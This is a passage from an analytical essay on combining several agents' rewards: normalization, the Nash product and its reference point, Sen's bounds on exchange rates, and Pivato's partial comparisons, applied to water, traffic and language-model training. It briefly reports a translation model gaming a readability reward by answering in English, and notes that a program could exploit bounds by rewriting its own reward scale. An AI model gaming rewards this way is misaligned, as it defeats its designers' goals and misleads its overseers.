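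In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) add a condition to Harsanyi's theorem that fixes the agents' weights, which the theorem leaves open. If only two agents disagree about a pair of lotteries, and their preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference by the equivalent change in an agent's chance of getting its best outcome instead of its worst. Moving from P2 to P1 is as good for agent 1 as an increase of 4/7 in that chance, and as bad for agent 2 as a decrease of 3/5. Since 3/5 is slightly more than 4/7, the group keeps P2.

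Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to range normalization because the range depends only on the most extreme scores. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. She has 1% credence in a theory that sorts actions into permissible and forbidden, with hardly any differences within each group. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Range normalization makes the lie as serious as the entire utilitarian scale, so the theory with 1% credence determines her choice. Variance normalization gives that theory less weight because all its scores lie far from their average.

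They argue for variance by treating a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence, so the distance from a theory's point to the nearest point with equal entries can measure its influence. Agent 1's returns from the four policies, (10, 6, 3, 5), are √26 away from (6, 6, 6, 6). Agent 2's are √13 away from their nearest point with equal entries. The two distances become equal at an exchange rate of √2, or 1.41, which selects P2. In general, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores.

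But that is true only of ordinary straight-line distance. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also ask how much a tiny increase in a theory's credence would improve the expected result by that theory's own standard. Under their assumptions, only variance normalization makes this improvement equal for all theories. If one counts only how often the extra credence changes the decision, not how much the change matters, the argument supports normalizing by the average gap between two options.

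These arguments rule out some arbitrary methods, but singling out variance normalization also requires a choice about what equal influence means. Variance normalization, unlike range normalization, also depends on how often each option appears on the list. If the list contained P1 four times, the exchange rate would rise to just over 1.5 and P3 would narrowly beat P2, so extra copies of agent 1's favourite would help agent 2.

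### Normalized rewards for language models

Variance normalization is also used to train language models on several rewards. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the score is a plain sum of the rewards, the reward that varies most has the most influence. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For one model, training on the plain sum raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English.

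Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them raised readability only to 0.69 but raised accuracy to 0.66. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the plain sum. Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling any of the rewards leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

This is narrow normalization, because each prompt is normalized separately. Accuracy therefore has as much influence on a prompt whose answers are almost equally accurate as on one whose answers differ widely in accuracy. Designers may also not want the rewards to have equal influence. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward in a similar way and let designers add weights afterwards. They found that the model often concentrated on the easiest goal, regardless of the weights. To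 fix this, they withheld the easier reward until the harder one reached a threshold, which is a priority order with a cutoff.

### Comparison or substitute

Normalization needs no information about how agents' rewards compare, since multiplying one agent's rewards by ten doesn't change the result. But it still produces an exchange rate between agents' rewards, so *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the normalization in *GDPO* as "a form of implicit reward weighting".

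Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three views that could lie behind normalizing. The person normalizing could think the rescaled returns show how the agents' gains really compare. They could accept that some agents have more at stake, but rescale anyway so that an agent with extraordinarily strong preferences does not dominate every decision. Or they could think no true comparison exists and just want a workable scale.

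The claim about real comparisons is hard to believe when the scale depends on the available options, because installing a doomsday button does not change how bad it is to harm someone. A broad method with a fixed list of decisions avoids this objection, but its exchange rate depends on which decisions are on the list. Karni and Weymark, following Robbins, call their use of the 0-to-1 scale a normative judgement, which treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. This seems a better description of what normalization does.

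Fairness is a stronger reason to normalize people's rewards than to normalize the scores of theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. The main reason to normalize theories' scores is to avoid fanaticism, in which a theory that almost nobody believes determines every choice because its numbers are huge.

Szabo and colleagues give the example of a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one person in immediate danger, and the left room may contain four. Under utilitarianism, which has 99% credence, left scores −1 and right scores −2. Under deontology, which has 1%, left scores −10,000 and right scores −1,000. The weighted sums are about −101 for left and −12 for right, so the robot goes right. Either kind of normalization would send it left.

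But Szabo and colleagues argue that such differences in scale cannot be "normalised away", because some theories do hold that certain acts, such as torture, are enormously wrong. They instead assume a common scale and limit the influence of extreme scores. One of their rules ranks actions by the credence-weighted median of the theories' scores, which also sends the robot left. With only two theories, however, this rule always follows the one with more credence, so it ignores stakes, as Nash voting does in a single decision.

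More recently, Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences vary by action. They reduce a theory's credence for particular actions when the circumstances make its verdict unreliable, for example when a robot has no time to predict the consequences. They show that a broad class of rules then violates weak Pareto. Suppose two theories both favour action a over action b, with the first scoring them at 10 and 9 and the second at 2 and 1. If the first theory has a credence of 10% for a and 50% for b, and the second has the rest, the weighted scores are 2.8 for a and 5 for b, so b is chosen even though both theories favour a.

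Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not think it is necessarily a defect. One could avoid it by keeping the credences fixed and including the doubt about consequences in the utilitarian theory's expected values. This would be more natural, since the robot's lack of time makes its predictions less reliable but does not make utilitarianism less likely to be true.

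Ecoffet and Lehman also mention that theories might share a scale that is just hard to find. Researchers could then infer the scale from people's answers about what a machine should do in many dilemmas. If the parties were agents instead of theories, the people answering might be the ones whose rewards were at stake.

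## Sharing water and roads: the Nash product and its reference point

Normalization sets each agent's scale from the available options, so adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. A group can avoid this by measuring every agent's gain from one fixed outcome, the reference point, and choosing the policy with the highest product of gains. The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule for bargaining in 1950. Control engineers at ETH Zurich now recommend it for sharing water, roads and electricity when nobody can compare the users' benefits.

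### From comparability to a formula

In 2025, Shilov and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a procedure for designers who must combine many users' costs into one number for a machine to minimize. The designer describes how each user evaluates the outcomes, decides what can be compared between users, and only then picks a formula that those comparisons permit. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a longer guide from the same group, adds that the designer should report the comparability level and the formula's parameters along with the system.

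The procedure relies on a theorem from social choice theory. The theorem assumes all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, and also that the group's ranking doesn't change abruptly when returns change slightly. The table shows the formulas that satisfy these conditions, with returns in place of costs.

| What can be compared | Formula | Choice among the four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Lowest return | P2 |
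| Units | Weighted sum of returns | P1 with equal weights |
| Levels and units | Average return, adjusted for inequality | P1 or P2 |
| Nothing | One agent's return | P1 or P3 |
| Nothing, but all returns are positive and each agent's zero is fixed | Product of returns | P2 |
| Nothing, but the rule may use a reference point | Product of gains over the reference point | P2 from (0, 0) |

Comparable levels alone would also permit a rule that looks only at the best-off agent, or at the median one. The engineers add a fairness condition to single out the lowest return. Taking from a better-off agent to help a worse-off one must never count as making the outcome worse, provided the two don't swap places and nobody else gains or loses.

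Even when levels and units are both comparable, the designer still has to decide how to adjust for inequality and by how much. One option is to take the average return and subtract a fraction γ of the gap between it and the lowest return. P1 then scores 5.5 − 4.5γ and P2 scores 5 − γ, so P1 scores higher if γ is below 1/7 and P2 scores higher if it is above.

### Why multiply the gains

If agent i's return is J_i under a policy and r_i at the reference point, the Nash product for two agents is

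(J₁ − r₁) · (J₂ − r₂)

With the reference point at (0, 0), the Nash product is 10 for P1, 24 for P2, 18 for P3 and 15 for P4. Multiplying agent 2's returns by 3 triples all four products, so P2 still has the largest. Adding a constant to agent 2's returns raises its return at the reference point by the same amount, so subtracting the reference return cancels the change.

The product compares percentages instead of units. Moving from P1 to P2 cuts agent 1's gain by 40% but quadruples agent 2's.

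Nash derived the formula from four conditions on what two bargainers should agree on, given the returns available and what each would get without an agreement:

- The agreement is Pareto optimal.
- Rescaling either bargainer's returns does not change it.
- If the situation is symmetric, both bargainers gain the same amount.
- Deleting options that the bargainers would not have chosen does not change it.

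The last condition has the same name as Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it is about choosing from a shorter list rather than ranking a pair of options.

The proof is short if the bargainers can use lotteries. We can rescale their returns so that the reference point is (0, 0) and the available point with the highest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1 when the point's probability was small enough. We then enlarge the problem to include every pair of nonnegative gains that add up to at most 2. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Deleting the extra points must leave the agreement unchanged, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

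Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, mention another argument from bargaining theory, that Nash's solution is the only equilibrium when bargainers take turns making offers. Strictly, this requires that the bargainers are equally patient and that very little time passes between offers.

### How one fixed outcome avoids the impossibility

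When agents' rewards cannot be compared, full independence excludes every rule except dictatorship, because a rule must treat the conflict between P1 and P2 the same way as the one between P2 and P3. The ETH framework replaces full independence with partial independence, which lets the ranking of two policies depend on how the agents evaluate one fixed outcome as well as the two policies.

The rescalings that turn the first conflict into the second now also move the reference point, from (0, 0) to about (−1.5, 3.3). So a rule that ranks P2 above P1 when the reference point is (0, 0) doesn't have to rank P3 above P2 with that same reference point.

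If a rule uses each agent's gain over the reference point, the only rescalings left multiply each agent's gains by a separate factor. Taking logarithms turns these factors into added constants. A continuous rule whose ranking stays the same when a separate constant is added to each agent's logarithm must rank policies by a weighted sum of the logarithms. This gives the same ranking as the product of the gains, with the weights as exponents. If the rule treats the agents alike, the exponents are equal.

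Elokda and colleagues write that the Nash product satisfies full independence, but the theorem establishes only partial independence. Adding P5, with returns of −10 and 0, changed the result under normalization, but P2 still wins under the Nash product. However, the ranking of P1 and P2 can change if the agents' returns at the reference point change.

The theorem also requires the reference point to be worse for every agent than every available policy. Otherwise, two losses could multiply to give a positive score.

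### Water in proportion to rights

Irrigation is the ETH group's main example of benefits that nobody can compare. It accounts for 70% of the world's freshwater use, and the value of extra water depends on the crop, the season and the rain. Suppose farm i gains q_i from each unit of water, but the planner does not know q_i. The farms hold water rights c_i, which serve as exponents, and the reference point is a season without water. If farm i receives x_i units, the planner maximizes the product of all the terms

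(q_i x_i)^(c_i)

The logarithm of this product is the sum of c_i log x_i plus a constant that contains all the unknown q_i, so the planner can find the best division without knowing them. At that division, c_i/x_i is the same for every farm, because otherwise moving a little water from one farm to another would increase the product. Each farm therefore gets water in proportion to its rights. With 60 units available, farms with rights of 1, 2 and 3 get 10, 20 and 30. Maximizing the plain sum of rewards would instead give all 60 units to the farm with the highest q_i.

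Many places already divide water this way, and the theorem gives the custom a justification. But the result depends on leaving the farmers' fixed costs out of the reference point. Suppose two farms have equal rights to 60 units of water, and one needs 20 units to recover what it spent on seed and pumps, while the other has no such costs. If the reference point is receiving no water, each farm gets 30 units. If the planner counts only what each farm earns beyond its costs, the first farm gets its 20 units plus half of the remaining 40, for a total of 40, and the other gets 20. The ETH group leaves these costs out because farmers may not disclose them and a planner could not easily check them. If costs counted, a farm could also get more water by exaggerating them.

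### Eighty commuters and two roads

In the group's traffic example, 40 long-distance commuters drive along a first stretch of road to a junction, where 40 short-distance commuters start. Everyone then takes either a fast or a slow road to the same destination. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the first stretch takes 20 minutes, the slow road takes 40 minutes, and the fast road takes half a minute multiplied by the number of commuters using it.

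If everyone chooses freely, all 80 commuters take the fast road, which then takes 40 minutes, the same as the slow road. A controller that sends 40 commuters along each road cuts the fast road's time to 20 minutes and minimizes the total delay. Who gets the fast road depends on the comparability level.

| Comparability level | Who takes the fast road | Long-distance trip | Short-distance trip |
|---|---|---|---|
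| Comparable units | Any 40 commuters | 40 or 60 minutes | 20 or 40 minutes |
| Full comparability, with some priority for the worst-off | The long-distance commuters | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| No comparison, with uncontrolled traffic as the reference point | Everyone, half the time | 50 minutes on average | 30 minutes on average |

Under the Nash product, everyone saves 10 minutes on average. The first stretch has no effect because long-distance commuters drive it with or without the controller.

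One argument for full comparability is that everyone has 24 hours in a day. The engineers argue for making no comparison because some people accept a long commute in return for a larger home, and others accept a smaller home in return for a shorter commute. Their argument is reasonable for people who had the choice, but not for those who live far away because they can't afford to live closer.

The formula also affects whether a toll seems to work. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) study how much efficiency is lost when travellers choose their own routes. They divide the highest welfare a planner could achieve by the welfare from the travellers' own choices, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. If they used total costs, adding the same unavoidable delay to every trip would push the ratio towards 1, so they use each traveller's gain over the cost at which that traveller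 would stay at home. The table shows the ratios for a small network with two travellers.

| Formula | No toll | Toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Nash product | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Lowest gain | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll lowers traffic efficiency as measured by the sum, raises it as measured by the product, and doesn't change the ratio for the lowest gain. The researchers also simulated 14,178 trips on a simplified map of Zurich, where tripling a low toll made traffic substantially more efficient by the sum but not by the other formulas. No toll in the tested range did better by the lowest gain than having none.

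These ratios are a poor guide to which toll is best for travellers. Each compares the routes drivers choose with the best routes under the same toll, so a toll that left everyone worse off could still lower the ratio.

### Taking turns in the fast lane

When the Nash product is applied to a single day, urgency does not affect the result. For example, if two drivers want the one free place in a fast lane, the product is highest when a coin toss decides, even if one trip is much more urgent than the other.

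Maximizing the Nash product over many days can take urgency into account without comparing the drivers' gains. Suppose getting the place is worth 1 to driver 1 every day, while it is worth 5 to driver 2 on one day in five and nothing on the others. The product is highest when driver 2 gets the place on its urgent days and driver 1 gets it the rest of the time. Their average daily gains are then 0.8 for driver 1 and 1 for driver 2, compared with 0.5 each from a daily coin toss. Neither driver could change the result by claiming that all its trips were ten times as urgent.

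Elokda and colleagues propose to achieve this with karma, a currency that people cannot buy or trade. Drivers bid karma for the fast lane, the winners pay, and the system shares the payments among all the drivers. A driver who always bids high soon runs short of karma. They prove that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium of such a system maximizes the Nash product of the drivers' long-run gains.

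### Who sets the reference point

Suppose the reference point in the four-policy example is (0, −10) instead of (0, 0). The product is now 110 for P1, 84 for P2, 48 for P3 and 65 for P4, so P1 wins. The policies are the same, but agent 2 has more to lose without an agreement, and it ends up with a return of 1 instead of 4. Measured from −10, P1 gives agent 2 a gain of 11, so the 3 extra units from P2 raise that gain by only 27%.

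Shilov and colleagues list several possible reference points, including the status quo, an outside option and a minimum level of service. For traffic, the ETH group prefers the status quo because it ensures that a new policy leaves nobody worse off. Hall and colleagues also consider how much information each reference point requires. When a grid cannot take all the power from household solar panels, they suggest using zero exports as the reference point. A household's gain is then proportional to the power it sells, which the operator can measure. If the reference point were zero production, the operator would also need to know how much the household values the power it uses itself.

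Using the outcome without an agreement as the reference point can reward an agent for an unfair advantage. Suppose two farms with equal rights share a river that carries 60 units of water, and each farm values every unit equally. Without an agreement, the upstream farm takes 40, the downstream farm gets 10, and 10 go to waste. Maximizing the Nash product from this reference point splits the wasted water equally, so the farms get 45 and 15. If the reference point is instead no water for either farm, each gets 30.

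Bargaining theorists can reply that the upstream farm would never agree to 30 when it can take 40 by itself. This is a good reply when agents are free to walk away, like two people planning to buy a robot together. It is much weaker when a public authority can enforce the division, because the authority doesn't need the upstream farm's consent.

An agent may also be able to worsen the reference point for others. If the upstream farm could credibly threaten to cut off the downstream farm's 10 units, maximizing the product would give them 50 and 10, even if the threat were never carried out. Similarly, agent 1 would raise its return from 6 to 10 by threatening to lower agent 2's fallback from 0 to −10. The threat would still raise agent 1's return if carrying it out meant losing as much as 8 units.

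In 1953, Nash extended the theory to let both bargainers choose threats before they negotiate. The extended theory may predict what hard bargainers would agree on, but it rewards the ability to do harm. A designer can instead fix the reference point before the agents can influence it, or use an outcome that none of them controls, such as no service for anyone. This seems better for public systems, though someone still has to decide which advantages are legitimate. For example, the upstream farm might have a long-standing legal claim to its 40 units.

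A designer could also give agent 2 a larger exponent. With the reference point at (0, −10), that exponent would need to be slightly more than twice agent 1's for P2 to have the highest product again.

A very distant reference point also affects which policy wins. If it is equally far below both agents' returns, equal changes in return become nearly equal percentage changes in gain, so the product ranks policies much as a plain sum would. In the four-policy example, P2 wins from (−10, −10), but P1, which has the highest total return, wins from (−20, −20). The units of the agents' rewards then matter again, because the designer has treated 20 units of one agent's reward as equivalent to 20 of the other's.

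### Learning rewards by trial and error

In these examples, the designer is assumed to know how gains depend on the outcome, at least up to scale. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that have to learn from experience. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees a random reward only for the action it picked. Here, each reward is a vector with one entry per goal. The average reward for the same action differs between agents, and they share their estimates over a network whose links change over time.

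Wang and Xu measure efficiency by Pareto regret. An action's regret is the smallest amount that must be added to every entry of its average reward vector so that no other action dominates it, and the total sums these amounts over all agents and rounds. If the actions were the four policies, choosing P4 would add 1 to the regret per round, because adding 1 to both entries gives (6, 4), which P2 no longer dominates. Choosing P1, P2 or P3 would add nothing, so an algorithm that always chose P1 would have no Pareto regret. Changing the units can change the size of the regret but not which policies have none.

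To choose among the efficient actions, Wang and Xu give each agent its own weights for the goals. A second algorithm then looks for the lottery over actions that maximizes the product of the agents' expected utilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm subtracts nothing from the utilities before multiplying them, so the reference point is a reward of 0 for everyone. Wang and Xu also average the rewards over all the agents, which treats differences in what the agents observe as noise and only differences in their weights as real disagreement.

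According to the paper, Pareto regret after T rounds grows no faster than log T for a given set of actions, or √T whatever the actions are. For the Nash product, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4). With 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000. Wang and Xu attribute the difference to fairness, because the Nash product limits how freely agents can pool their observations. But these are upper limits on two different quantities, so the difference may come partly from the algorithms or the proofs.

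The proof outlined for the log T limit also has a gap. It requires the margin of error for an inefficient action to shrink below half the action's distance from the Pareto front. This can't happen, because that distance is at most 1 and the margin includes a constant greater than 1. The algorithm may still work well, since the constant is the same for every action, but the limit needs a different proof.

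### Several parties training one language model

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use the Nash product in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method fits one reward function to everyone's choices. In the paper's example, half the people value answers A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 1/2 and 1. In the combined data, each answer wins half its comparisons with each other answer, so the data don't show that B is a compromise.

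If the data show which party made each choice, the method can learn a separate reward function for each party. The Nash product is then 1/4 for B and 0 for A and C. Maximizing the lowest reward also selects B, but the sum of the rewards is 1 for all three answers.

Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties' reward functions depend on a few shared features, so one party's choices can help estimate another's rewards. Their method picks the policy that does best under cautious estimates of those rewards. They prove limits on how far this policy can fall short of the best one, whether the designer maximizes the sum of the rewards, their Nash product or the lowest reward.

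Choices between answers show differences between rewards but not a zero point, so the Nash product also needs a reference point. In the example, that point is each party's least favourite answer. Always using the worst answer on the list would bring back the weakness of normalization.

The method also takes the parties and their weights as given. With equal exponents, a party of ten people would have as much influence as a party of a million, and a group could gain influence by splitting into two parties. Zhong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, but they acknowledge later work showing that a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences.

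## Rough comparisons only: Sen's bounds on exchange rates

The Nash product needs no exchange rate between agents' rewards, but it also makes no use of what a designer may roughly know about that rate. In the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) gives an example in which very rough knowledge is enough. Few people would hesitate to say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Almost any exchange rate supports this judgement, but dominance cannot, because Nero was better off with the fire.

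Suppose Nero gained 10 units of reward from the fire in Rome and a million other Romans lost one unit each. The fire raised the total only if one unit of Nero's reward was worth more than 100,000 units of another Roman's. We can reject an exchange rate that high without knowing whether the right rate is 1/2 or 50.

### A set of admissible weights

In 1970 Sen developed "a continuum of intermediate assumptions" between full comparability and none. The model gives each agent a weight and adds up the weighted returns, but it uses a whole set of admissible weights instead of a single list. Policy x is at least as good as policy y if

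w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) ≥ 0

for every admissible list of weights w₁ to wₙ, where x₁ is agent 1's return from x. If the sum is also above zero for at least one list, x ranks above y. If some lists favour x and others favour y, the pair stays unranked.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes the true weights in this model as an unknown member of a convex cone, a set that also contains every positive multiple of an admissible list and every mixture of two. Including these multiples and mixtures doesn't change the ranking, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no comparison, and if x ranks higher under two lists, it also ranks higher under any mixture of them.

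If every list of positive weights is admissible, x ranks above y only when x dominates y. If only one list and its multiples are admissible, the model ranks all policies by a weighted sum, as utilitarians do. Removing lists from the set moves the ranking from the first case towards the second. This never reverses the order of two policies, though it can turn a strict preference into a tie.

*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) describes Sen's family of such rankings, whose degree of comparability runs from 0 for the Pareto ranking to 1 for the utilitarian one. With two agents, we can measure this degree by dividing the lowest admissible exchange rate by the highest. It is 0 if the rate could be anything and 1 if we know it exactly. Changing an agent's units multiplies both bounds by the same number, so the degree stays the same.

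Bounds on w give the same ranking in either agent's units, whereas assigning probabilities to w made the best policy depend on whose unit stayed constant. The ranking also satisfies independence, so adding a disastrous policy such as P5 would not change how the others compare, although it did under normalization.

### Bounds for the four policies

In the four-policy example, each pair of policies changes order at no more than one exchange rate.

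| Pair | Better at low w | Better at high w | Order changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 and P4 | P4 | P3 | 2/3 |
| P1 and P2 | P1 | P2 | 4/3 |
| P1 and P3 | P1 | P3 | 7/5 |
| P2 and P3 | P2 | P3 | 3/2 |
| P1 and P4 | P1 | P4 | 5/2 |
| P2 and P4 | P2 | P2 | Never |

A pair stays unranked only if its rate in the last column lies strictly between the bounds. If we know that w is between 0.5 and 1.2, P1 ranks above all the others, and the only unranked pair is P3 and P4. If w is between 1.4 and 2, P2 and P3 rank above P1 but are unranked relative to each other.

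The degree of comparability measures how far apart the bounds on w are, but the choice of policy also depends on where they lie. The bounds that select P1 have a degree of about 0.42, while the tighter bounds that leave two policies have a degree of 0.7. A lower bound alone can even rank all the policies. If w is at least 5/2, the ranking is P3, P2, P4, P1, although the degree is 0 because w has no upper limit.

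A machine that treats incomparable policies as ties can drift to P4. Bounds can prevent this even if they leave P1, P2 and P3 unranked. Any bounds between 2/3 and 5/2 are enough, because they rank P4 below each of the other three.

Without lotteries, a policy can also remain unbeaten even though it is not the best at any admissible rate. Suppose P2 gave agent 2 a return of 3.8 instead of 4, and w is between 1.3 and 1.5. P1 beats P2 only when w is below about 1.43, and P3 beats P2 only when w is above about 1.36. At least one of them therefore beats P2 at every admissible w, but neither does so over the whole range.

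### How rough the bounds can be

Sen argues that limited comparisons are often enough for a definite decision. For example, suppose a designer has put the rewards of a group of any size on a provisional scale, and is confident that no agent's unit is worth more than k times another's. In the worst case for a change, every loser counts k times as much as every winner, so the change is an improvement whenever total gains on the provisional scale are at least k times total losses.

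Suppose there are ten agents whose returns are independent draws from the same bell curve. Dominance ranks about one pair of policies in 512. The rule ranks about 3% of pairs with k = 10 and about 42% with k = 2. Knowing the exchange rates only to within a factor of two therefore makes it possible to rank about 200 times as many pairs as dominance does.

The shape of a front also affects how many policies remain. If the front for two agents is a quarter circle, with returns from 0 to 1, bounds of 1/2 and 2 keep the middle 41% of it. With the thirty prizes worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, one agent gains exactly what the other loses, so bounds of 0.99 and 1.01 do not rank any pair of policies, and more than a billion remain. Bounds of 1.01 and 100 leave only the policy that gives every prize to agent 2.

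### Pivato's ordering of personal states

Sen's bounds concern units, whereas the mathematician Marcus Pivato starts from judgements about who is better off. If Zara's family is healthy and safe while Juan's is in a concentration camp, Zara is better off than Juan. If their circumstances are similar, it may be impossible to tell which of them is better off.

Pivato describes a personal state as a combination of a person's psychology and physical circumstances, and assumes a partial ordering of these states. The ordering must agree with each person's preferences about their own circumstances. For any state of one person, every other person must also have a state that is clearly at least as good and one that is clearly no better.

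A comparison may be missing because nobody knows the true answer, just as observers may be unsure which of two distant events happened first. Or it may be missing because there is no answer, as in special relativity, where some pairs of distant events have no definite order. The model works for both cases, but more research could fill the gaps only in the first.

Even a few comparisons of this kind can settle a conflict. In an example that Pivato takes from Harsanyi, Jack and Isolde both want a spare ticket to a Chopin concert. Isolde is a pianist who has complained for months about missing it, while Jack just wants an evening out, and they are otherwise about equally well off. From worst to best, the states are Isolde without the ticket, Jack without it, Jack with it and Isolde with it. Giving Isolde the ticket is better. The worse-off person is then Jack, who is better off without it than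 Isolde would be, and the better-off person is Isolde, who is better off with it than Jack would be.

This method, the Suppes-Sen rule, prefers one outcome to another if we can pair the people in it one-to-one with people in the other outcome who are no better off. It is very cautious. If a rich 51% of the population each gave up a little money so that a destitute 49% could each gain a fortune, the rule might not count the change as an improvement, because there would be too few winners to pair with the losers.

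Pivato's approximate egalitarian rule drops the requirement to pair everyone with a different person. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every person in x, somebody in y is no better off. If all states are comparable, this is maximin. Suppose two agents' returns have the same units, but their zero points may differ by up to δ. One agent is then clearly better off than the other only if its return is more than δ higher. If δ is below 5, P2 ranks above P1 because both agents under P2 are clearly better off than agent 2 is under P1. Agent 2 gets 4 instead of 1, and agent 1 gets 6, which is 5 more than agent 2's return under P1.

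By the same reasoning, P2 ranks above P3 only if δ is below 1. The rule therefore leaves only P2 when δ is below 1, P2 and P3 when δ is at least 1 but below 5, and all three when δ is 5 or more.

Pivato shows that if the machine may use lotteries, the rule keeps exactly the points on the front where the two returns differ by at most δ. When δ is 1, these are the lotteries that follow P3 with a probability between 20% and 60% and P2 otherwise. Agent 1's return ranges from 3 to 10 on the whole front, but only from 4.2 to 5.4 on this part.

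The approximate utilitarian rule ranks one outcome above another if it would be better for someone with an equal chance of being each person in it. With two agents, the rule is equivalent to Sen's bounds on w and keeps the points where the front's slope lies between two limits. Pivato proves that any ranking of gambles between whole outcomes must agree with this rule wherever the rule gives an answer, if the ranking follows unanimous comparisons, treats people alike and stays consistent when gambles are mixed. These conditions do not determine how to rank the gambles that the rule leaves unranked.

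### Comparisons between pairs of agents

A designer who has to compare ten agents could start by comparing two at a time. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) study groups in which both individuals and coalitions have preferences, though a coalition's may be incomplete. They assume the Extended Pareto Rule, which holds that if two coalitions that share no members both prefer x to y, so does the combined coalition.

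The rule imposes a "no arbitrage" condition, like the one that keeps traders from making money by exchanging currencies in a circle. If a unit of agent 2's reward is worth 2 units of agent 1's, and a unit of agent 3's is worth 3 units of agent 2's, then a unit of agent 3's must be worth 6 units of agent 1's. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but nine exact comparisons are enough to fix their weights, as long as the comparisons connect all ten agents.

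When the comparisons are rough, the designer's choice of which pairs to compare affects how wide the bounds are for the other pairs. Suppose the upper bound for each compared pair is twice the lower one. If the designer compares each agent with the next, from agent 1 to agent 10, the upper bound for agents 1 and 10 is 512 times the lower one. If the designer instead compares each of the other agents with agent 1, the upper bound for any pair is at most four times the lower one.

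Extra comparisons can narrow the bounds further. Suppose the rates between agents 1 and 2 and between agents 2 and 3 are each between 1 and 2, so the rate between agents 1 and 3 is between 1 and 4. If a direct comparison puts that last rate between 3 and 6, it must be between 3 and 4. Each of the other two rates must then be at least 1.5.

### Where the bounds could come from

Pivato notes that Bezembinder and Van Acker criticized Sen's model in 1987. They argued that we can infer from one person's choices how that person weighs several goals, but we cannot infer from a group's choices how its members' utilities compare. Someone therefore has to establish the bounds as facts before the group chooses. Their criticism fairly describes what the model leaves out, but it does not show that the facts are unavailable, and the case of Nero suggests that some are easy to find.

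For artificial agents, the units of reward have to be fixed before the bounds on w are set. If the bounds are 1.4 and 2 and agent 1 then doubles all its reported returns, P1 wins, even though only the numbers have changed. A program that can rewrite its own reward scale could exploit this, so the designer has to set the bounds for one version of the reward functions and revise them whenever the units change.

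People could then judge what the rewards stand for. Pivato suggests having each member of a jury make a complete set of comparisons, and keeping only those on which all the members agree. Suppose three jurors set w at 1.2, 1.45 and 1.7. They agree that P4 is worse than the other three policies, but disagree on how to rank those three. As with a large oligarchy, one juror with extreme views can block almost every comparison.

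Pivato requires unanimity because majority voting among jurors can produce cycles. With two agents, the jurors disagree about only one exchange rate, so the majority always sides with the middle juror, who here would choose P2, and no cycle occurs. With three or more agents, the jurors can disagree about several rates at once, and cycles become possible.

Jurors may find it easier to judge cases than to name a rate. If they agree that agent 1 should give up one unit so that agent 2 can gain one, w is at least 1. If they agree that agent 1 should not give up two units for the same gain, w is at most 2. Each such judgement rules out some weights, so a designer can start with easy cases and stop when one policy remains.

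It is tempting to use objective measures instead, and to call one agent better off than another if it scores higher on all of them. Pivato, citing Pattanaik and Xu, explains why this fails if agents have even slightly different preferences. Suppose a designer scores two delivery robots on battery charge and parcels delivered. Robot A cares more about charge and prefers scores of (2, 1) to (1, 2), while robot B cares more about parcels and has the opposite preference. The comparisons then form a circle:

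1. A is better off with (2, 1) than with (1.01, 2.01), by its own preference.
2. A with (1.01, 2.01) is better off than B with (1, 2), because both scores are higher.
3. B is better off with (1, 2) than with (2.01, 1.01), by its own preference.
4. B with (2.01, 1.01) is better off than A with (2, 1), because both scores are higher.

The designer could require a much larger lead on every measure before comparing two robots. This can prevent the circle if the scores stay within a limited range and the robots' preferences are not too different, but it also leaves more pairs unranked.

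Money is another possible measure when the agents have human owners, who could say how much they would pay for a policy. Pivato objects that this favours the rich, who may bid more just because an extra dollar usually matters less to them.

The bounds can be tighter for agents that closely resemble each other. In one of Pivato's models, two people's scales can differ by at most a factor that grows with the psychological distance between them. The distance between two copies of the same program with the same reward function would be zero, so their units would count equally. For programs that differ, a designer would have to decide which differences matter.

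All these methods rely on somebody's intuition. This is a serious objection when the bounds are narrow enough to decide a close case. It is much less serious when the bounds are wide, because people with very different intuitions can accept the same bounds.

### Training only for admissible weights

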